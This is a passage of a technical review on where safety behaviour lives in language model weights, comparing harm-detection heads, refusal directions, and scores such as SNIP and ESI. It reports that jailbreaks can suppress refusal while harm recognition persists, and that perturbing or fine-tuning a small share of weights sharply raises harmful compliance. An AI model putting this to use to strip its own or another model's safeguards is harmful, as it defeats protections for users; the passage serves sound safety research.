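Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, compared the two senses in a real model. They trained a linear classifier on the output of each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-2 7B Chat. For more than half the heads, the classifier distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. Removing the most accurate heads weakened safety less than removing individual weights selected by a sensitivity score, when both reduced general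 ability by the same amount. Part of the difference may arise because removing a head removes about two million weights at once. But we would also expect this difference if most heads only carry information about harmfulness. Residual connections carry each layer's output forward, so once one head has detected a harmful word, the outputs of many later heads can reflect this without contributing to the refusal.

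Some of the heads that detect harm do contribute to refusal. In *From Detection to Refusal*, Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) compared requests that differ by one word, such as "how to make a bomb" and "how to make a model", to find heads that attend more to the harmful word. They separately identified "refusal heads", whose output during a reply points in the direction that distinguishes refusals from helpful answers. Switching off the detection heads weakened the refusal heads' contribution, and switching off certain MLP neurons between the two sets of heads weakened it more. They used random heads and neurons as the control.

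Chu and colleagues also strengthened all three groups by scaling up their output weights. Across six models, the share of safe replies under GCG attacks rose from 43.2% to 69.7%, and average accuracy on four ordinary benchmarks fell by 1.7%. So the parameters that detect harm can differ from those that produce refusals and still belong to the same causal chain.

### Recognising harm without refusing

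A model can recognise a harmful request and answer it anyway. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found one direction in the activations for harmfulness and another for refusal. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal in place. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions also had little effect on the harmfulness signal. *HARC* (2026) also describes the two directions as separable, and proposes fine-tuning that couples them.

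Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to the activations for a harmless request can make the model refuse, so Zhao and colleagues used another test to distinguish them. They appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, and had the model answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer for harmless requests from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

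The unchanged "No" is ambiguous. In the comments on their LessWrong post, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers suggest that the refusal direction may directly elicit refusal words. If "No" is such a word, the model could produce it whether or not it represented the request as harmful. The switch to "Certainly" is better evidence that the harmfulness direction represents something other than refusal.

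These are directions in activations, not sets of weights, but they show how a parameter could still separate harmful prompts from harmless ones after a model has stopped refusing. GradSafe's signal seems more closely tied to refusal, since it missed nearly all successful jailbreaks.

### Sensitivity scores

To look for causally important weights, researchers estimate how much a behaviour would change if a weight changed. To first order, the answer is the gradient multiplied by the change in the weight. This is also the basis for filtering training data with gradients, but here the aim is to rank weights instead of examples. Three scores for a weight w are

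gradient size = |∂L/∂w|

SNIP = |w × ∂L/∂w|

Expected Safety Impact = |σ(w) × ∂S/∂w|

Ranking weights by gradient size assumes that every weight would change by the same amount. SNIP, a method from research on shrinking neural networks, estimates how much the loss L would change if a weight were set to zero. Both methods compute L on safe replies to harmful requests. Wei and colleagues used Llama-2's own refusals as these replies and took the absolute value of the score for each example before averaging.

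*Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, April 2026) introduced Expected Safety Impact (ESI). ESI replaces the loss with S, the average safety of the model's replies to harmful requests, and uses the standard deviation σ to estimate how far a weight would typically move during fine-tuning. They compute σ from one saved copy of the model, in which each weight has a single value, so σ is presumably the standard deviation of a group of weights, such as those in the same matrix.

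The following example uses two invented weights and the same gradient for all three scores, although ESI would normally take its gradient from S.

| | Weight A | Weight B |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Gradient | 3 | 2 |
| Standard deviation | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Gradient size | 3 | 2 |
| SNIP | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| ESI | 0.12 | 0.04 |

Gradient size and ESI rank A first, but SNIP ranks B first because A is already so close to zero that removing it would do little. Moving A by a typical amount would have a larger effect. ESI doesn't always agree with gradient size. If the two standard deviations were swapped, the ESI scores would be 0.06 for A and 0.08 for B, and ESI would rank B first.

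If σ is the spread of a whole matrix, every weight in that matrix has the same σ. ESI then ranks weights within a matrix by gradient alone, and σ affects only comparisons between weights from different matrices.

### A gradient for judged safety

GradSafe needs only the gradient for one fixed word, whereas ESI needs the gradient of a safety score for replies the model writes itself. Qi and colleagues compute it as follows:

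1. Sample harmful requests from AdvBench and let the model reply.
2. Have a judge model, Llama Guard 3, estimate the probability that each reply is safe. The average is the estimate of S.
3. Replace each chosen token with a soft mixture of all the tokens the model could have chosen.
4. Translate the mixture into the judge's vocabulary, using a table of zeros and ones that pairs identical tokens.
5. Backpropagate from the judge's probability, through the mixture, to the model's weights.

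Step 3 is necessary because choosing a token is all or nothing. A tiny change in a weight usually leaves the chosen word unchanged, and occasionally flips it to another, so there is no useful slope. The softened version, called Gumbel-softmax, adds random noise g to the model's token scores z, divides by a temperature τ, and applies softmax:

y = softmax((z + g) / τ)

Suppose that after adding noise, "Sorry" has a score of 2.1 and "Sure" has 1.3. At a temperature of 1, the mixture is 69% "Sorry". At 0.5 it is 83%, and at 0.1 it is 99.97%, which is almost the same as choosing "Sorry". A low temperature therefore makes the mixture more like real text, but it can also flatten the slope of the share of "Sorry" with respect to its score. That slope is 0.21 at a temperature of 1 and 0.003 at 0.1.

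The translation in step 4 also loses information, because a token with no exact match in the judge's vocabulary contributes nothing to the gradient. But the choice of judge seems to matter little. When Qi and colleagues replaced Llama Guard 3 with GPTFuzz, a much smaller classifier with a different vocabulary, most results in the test below changed by less than one percentage point, and the largest change was 2.7 points.

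### Disturbing the highest-scoring weights

If a score finds weights that safe behaviour depends on, disturbing those weights should damage safety more than disturbing others. Qi and colleagues added random noise to the top-scoring weights in eight models and measured the attack success rate, here the share of harmful requests that the model fully complied with, as judged by GPT-4o. They used AdvBench to compute the scores and took the test requests from HarmBench and WildJailbreak. The table shows the HarmBench rates, in per cent, after they disturbed 1% of the weights.

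| Model | Undisturbed | Random | Gradient size | SNIP | ESI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 15.3 | 15.6 | 32.4 | 37.6 | 59.1 |
| Llama3-70B | 16.2 | 16.9 | 37.5 | 42.8 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.0 | 13.4 | 17.4 | 19.2 | 37.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, pretrained only | 55.1 | 55.1 | 55.3 | 56.0 | 78.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.1 | 21.2 | 40.1 | 47.0 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.1 | 9.4 | 12.5 | 15.4 | 33.1 |

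ESI had the largest effect on every model. On Llama3-8B, no other score raised the rate above 37.6%. The sensitive weights also seem concentrated at the top of the ranking, since disturbing only 0.1% of Llama3-8B's weights raised the rate to 42.4%, while disturbing 5% raised it to 62.0%. The random control shows that noise in just any 1% of the weights would not have had the same effect.

The experiment doesn't show why ESI beats the other scores. ESI differs from gradient size in both its judged safety score and its use of σ, and Qi and colleagues don't test either difference alone. They also don't say how large the noise was or whether it was the same for every weight. If they scaled it to each weight's standard deviation, the test would favour ESI, because ESI is based on changes scaled that way.

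The first-order formula predicts that random noise should make a model safer about as often as it makes it less safe, because the noise raises a weight as often as it lowers it. But attack success rose every time, so the damage must come largely from effects the formula leaves out. The weights that ESI selects are clearly sensitive, but the formula is only a rough guide to what happens when they change.

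Qi and colleagues also don't report how well the disturbed models handled ordinary tasks. The models can't have been badly broken, because an attack counts as successful only if the reply carries out the request. But the disturbed weights might support general abilities as well as safety.

Wei and colleagues found this problem with SNIP. Removing the weights with the top safety scores from Llama-2 7B Chat destroyed its safety, but also cut its average accuracy on six ordinary tasks from 0.58 to about 0.35. They then excluded weights that also scored highly on ordinary instructions, a step ESI doesn't have. Removing the remaining top-scoring weights, less than 3% of the total, still made nearly all the harmful requests succeed, while accuracy stayed above 0.5. This is better evidence that some weights matter more for safety than for other abilities.

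### Where the critical weights lie

Qi and colleagues added up the ESI scores in each layer and found that the critical weights in ordinary ("dense") models were concentrated in the middle layers, especially in the value matrices. These matrices determine what information an attention head passes on from the positions it attends to. In mixture-of-experts models, which have several alternative MLPs in a layer and use only some of them for each token, the critical weights were mostly in the experts of the late layers.

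Summing scores favours larger components. This can't explain the value matrices' high total, because they are smaller than the MLP matrices. In mixture-of-experts models, however, the experts hold most of the weights, so their share of the total score would be large even if each weight's score were ordinary. The shift towards later layers is harder to attribute to size.

Chu and colleagues found detection heads mainly in the early and middle layers and refusal heads in later ones, which fits the importance of the middle layers in dense models. Wei and colleagues found that the weights important for safety and those important for ordinary tasks overlapped less in MLPs than in attention. This is compatible with the ESI results, because a value matrix could be important for both safety and ordinary tasks.

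### Training the critical weights

If safety depends heavily on a few weights, training only those weights should be an efficient way to improve it. Qi and colleagues took three pretrained models that had no safety training and trained 1% of the weights on 800 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. The table shows attack success rates (%) on HarmBench. The safety-neuron score ranks rows and columns of weight matrices by how much the model's internal representation changes without them.

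| Model | Before | Random 1% | Top 1% by safety-neuron score | Top 1% by ESI | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 41.2 | 32.7 | 17.0 | 5.2 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.4 | 61.2 | 29.7 | 7.2 | 6.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 55.1 | 46.2 | 21.8 | 4.1 | 2.9 |

Training only the top 1% of weights by ESI worked almost as well as training every weight. The exact figures are a little uncertain because the paper gives 9.1% for Llama3-8B and 10.1% for Qwen2.5-14B when discussing what appears to be the same experiment. Either way, ESI did far better than random selection.

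*Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) uses a stricter control, an equal share of random neurons from the same layers. Training the safety neurons it identifies worked better than training these random neurons, so the choice of layers alone does not explain the gain.

These experiments show which weights change behaviour most when trained, and these may not be the weights that already controlled refusal. The three models in the table had not been through refusal training, so the selected weights acquired most of their role in refusal during the experiment. Weights that respond strongly to safety training might respond just as strongly to other kinds of training.

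Training on refusals alone could also make a model refuse harmless requests. Qi and colleagues found that scores for maths, general knowledge and coding hardly changed, but they don't report a test for unnecessary refusals, like XSTest. *NeST* (2026), which also trains only selected safety neurons, includes harmless requests with helpful answers in its training data to avoid this problem.

### Freezing them during fine-tuning

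In the opposite experiment, Wei and colleagues froze the weights with the highest SNIP safety scores to protect them while fine-tuning Llama-2 7B Chat on ordinary Alpaca examples. The cells show how often the fine-tuned model failed to refuse harmful requests.

| Weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

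Freezing two thirds of the weights gave little protection once fine-tuning used 50 examples. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the existing safety mechanism instead of damaging it. If so, the frozen weights could be causally important without being enough to keep the model safe.

Freezing worked much better for Qi and colleagues, who trained only the 10% of weights with the lowest ESI scores. Training these weights on the maths problems in GSM8K raised Llama3-8B's attack success rate on HarmBench from 15.0% to 15.6%, whereas training a random 10% raised it to 26.1%. Accuracy on the task was nearly the same, at 78.0% and 77.8%. Across three models and three tasks, training the low-scoring weights raised the attack success rate by at most 1.1 points on HarmBench and 2.0 points on WildJailbreak.

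The two results are compatible because the experiments left different weights free to change. Qi and colleagues froze 90% of the weights, including many with middling scores, while Wei and colleagues left at least a third trainable. The training data also differed, and GSM8K may weaken refusal less than Alpaca, which weakened it in all seven chat models in an earlier study. Qi and colleagues' results therefore show that the least sensitive weights are fairly safe to train, but not that protecting only the top 1% would be enough.

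### Different data, different regions

In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (February 2026), Li, Su and colleagues raise a more basic problem. If a model has a definite safety region, a method should find the same region whichever harmful requests it uses. They call this convergent identifiability. They argue that earlier work tested whether changing a region affects safety and spares other abilities, but not whether the region stays the same when the harmful requests change.

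They ran published methods on ten datasets each: the method's original data and nine samples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a large safety collection. The models came from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with Gemma and Phi-3 added for one method. They measured agreement by intersection over union (IoU), the number of components selected with all ten datasets divided by the number selected with at least one. They then removed components that also ranked highly on ordinary instructions and measured the IoU again. The table also includes Wanda, which scores a weight by its size and the strength of its inputs, without using a gradient.

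| Method | What it selects | IoU | IoU without components for ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Single weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Single weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Rows and columns | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | Weights in LoRA updates | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

SafeNeuron is the safety-neuron score that Qi and colleagues compared with ESI. The overlap between datasets falls after the exclusion step, so much of the original overlap is not specific to safety. This is a difficulty for Wei and colleagues' method, which needs that step to avoid damaging general abilities.

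Adding data doesn't reliably make the identified region stable either. Li and colleagues applied SafeNeuron to Llama-3 8B, adding the datasets one at a time. When the last dataset was another sample from PKU-SafeRLHF, the overlap fell by only 3.3% and seemed to be levelling off. When they reversed the order, adding the method's original dataset last reduced the overlap by 23.7%. The region had stabilised for prompts from one source, but not for harmful requests in general.

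The subject of the requests also affects which regions are selected. When each dataset covered one kind of harm, SNIP and Wanda selected more similar regions for more similar subjects, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.77. For SafeNeuron, the correlations were only 0.12 to 0.28. The SNIP and Wanda correlations were calculated from five categories, or ten pairs, so some could be due to chance.

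SafeLayer selects a block of neighbouring layers in two stages, which correspond closely to the discriminative and causal senses of "safety-critical". The first finds the layers where the model's representations of harmful and harmless requests begin to diverge, and Li and colleagues saw the same pattern with all ten datasets. The second scales the weights of candidate layers up or down and counts refusals to find where the block ends. This result was not stable, because different sets of requests gave different boundaries. Li and colleagues also couldn't reproduce the published refusal counts, for which the original evaluation code was unavailable.

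### How strict the overlap measure is

SNIP's IoU of 0.29 for the top 1% of weights in Llama-2 7B Chat could still reflect substantial agreement between datasets. The measure becomes stricter with every dataset added, because a weight is excluded from the intersection if even one dataset does not select it. For example, if ten datasets each select 100 weights, of which 80 are common to all ten and 20 are unique to that dataset, the union contains 80 + 200 = 280 weights and the IoU is 80/280, or 0.29.

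That is the most favourable case. If each of the remaining weights were shared by nine datasets, an IoU of 0.29 would mean that only about 31 of every 100 weights selected with each dataset were common to all ten. Either way, the agreement is far above chance, since ten random selections of 1% of the weights would have practically none in common. SNIP evidently finds some weights repeatedly, but which others it selects depends on the data.

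### How both papers can be right

Li and colleagues say they are assessing the methods' consistency, not denying that the methods work. They tested whether a method selects the same weights each time, while Qi and colleagues tested whether one selection affects behaviour. Many different selections could affect behaviour. Suppose 3% of a model's weights strongly affect safety and a method selects a random third of them for each dataset. Two selections would have an IoU of 0.2, and ten would have almost no weights in common, yet disturbing any one selection could make the model less safe.

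Qi and colleagues' results partly test this idea, because weights selected with AdvBench affected behaviour on HarmBench and WildJailbreak. The selected weights can therefore affect behaviour on new requests, even if using those requests for selection would have identified different weights. But nobody has measured the stability of ESI. It may be more stable than SNIP or have the same problem, since both depend on gradients from a particular sample of requests.

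Redundancy would also explain why Wei and colleagues failed to protect a model by freezing weights. Li and colleagues suggest that other neurons may take over the function of frozen ones. If so, freezing a region found with one dataset could leave many equally important weights free to change.

Alternatively, the scores may identify weights that matter for nearly everything. The evidence in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) comes from five Llama and Qwen models.

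Ponkshe and colleagues identified the directions in which alignment had changed the weights most, then fine-tuned the models on either maths problems or harmful answers. Keeping only the part of the fine-tuning update along those directions preserved more of the maths skill than keeping an equally large random part, but it also preserved more of the harmfulness. Removing that part reduced both together. They conclude that these directions contribute strongly to learning in general and are not specific to safety.

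Their study concerns directions that combine many weights, so it doesn't rule out individual weights that matter mainly for safety. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) gives some support to both sides. The safety neurons it identified were few and consistent across trials, but they overlapped heavily with the neurons for helpfulness.

A direct test would be to compute ESI separately for several kinds of harm, then measure how much the selected weights overlap and what effects they have. If weights selected with requests about fraud also affected refusals about weapons, the selections would be interchangeable in practice, even if their IoU was low. Measuring ordinary abilities at the same time would show whether the shared effect was specific to safety.

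### GradSafe's own slices

Nobody appears to have changed the weights in GradSafe's selected slices and measured the effect on refusals. Xie and colleagues compared detection with and without selection, which tests only whether selection helps distinguish unsafe prompts from safe ones. Chiniya and colleagues select slices in a similar way and can make a reply open with a refusal, but they do this by inserting words into the reply rather than changing weights.

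Qi and colleagues cite GradSafe as an example of scoring parameters by gradient size, but GradSafe selects slices by gradient direction, regardless of size. Their results for gradient size are therefore not a test of GradSafe's slices. Li and colleagues didn't test the slices either.

GradSafe's slices may not be a good selection of the weights that control safe behaviour, because GradSafe chooses them from four prompts and they may cover about 15% of the weights in the layers. ESI needs 1% or less for a large effect. But a region as large as GradSafe's probably includes many causally important weights by chance.

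Without changing the model, researchers could first count how many of the top 1% of weights by ESI fall inside GradSafe's slices. If the slices cover 15% of the weights, about 15% of the top ESI weights should fall inside them by chance. A much higher share would suggest that ESI and GradSafe identify related parameters.

Researchers could disturb the selected slices and, as a control, separately disturb an equal number of random slices from the same matrices with gradients of similar size. They could then compare the effects on refusals and on ordinary tasks. They could also test how well the gradients of the top ESI weights detect unsafe prompts. If these gradients did no better than those of random weights, a parameter's influence on refusal would be a poor guide to its usefulness for detection.
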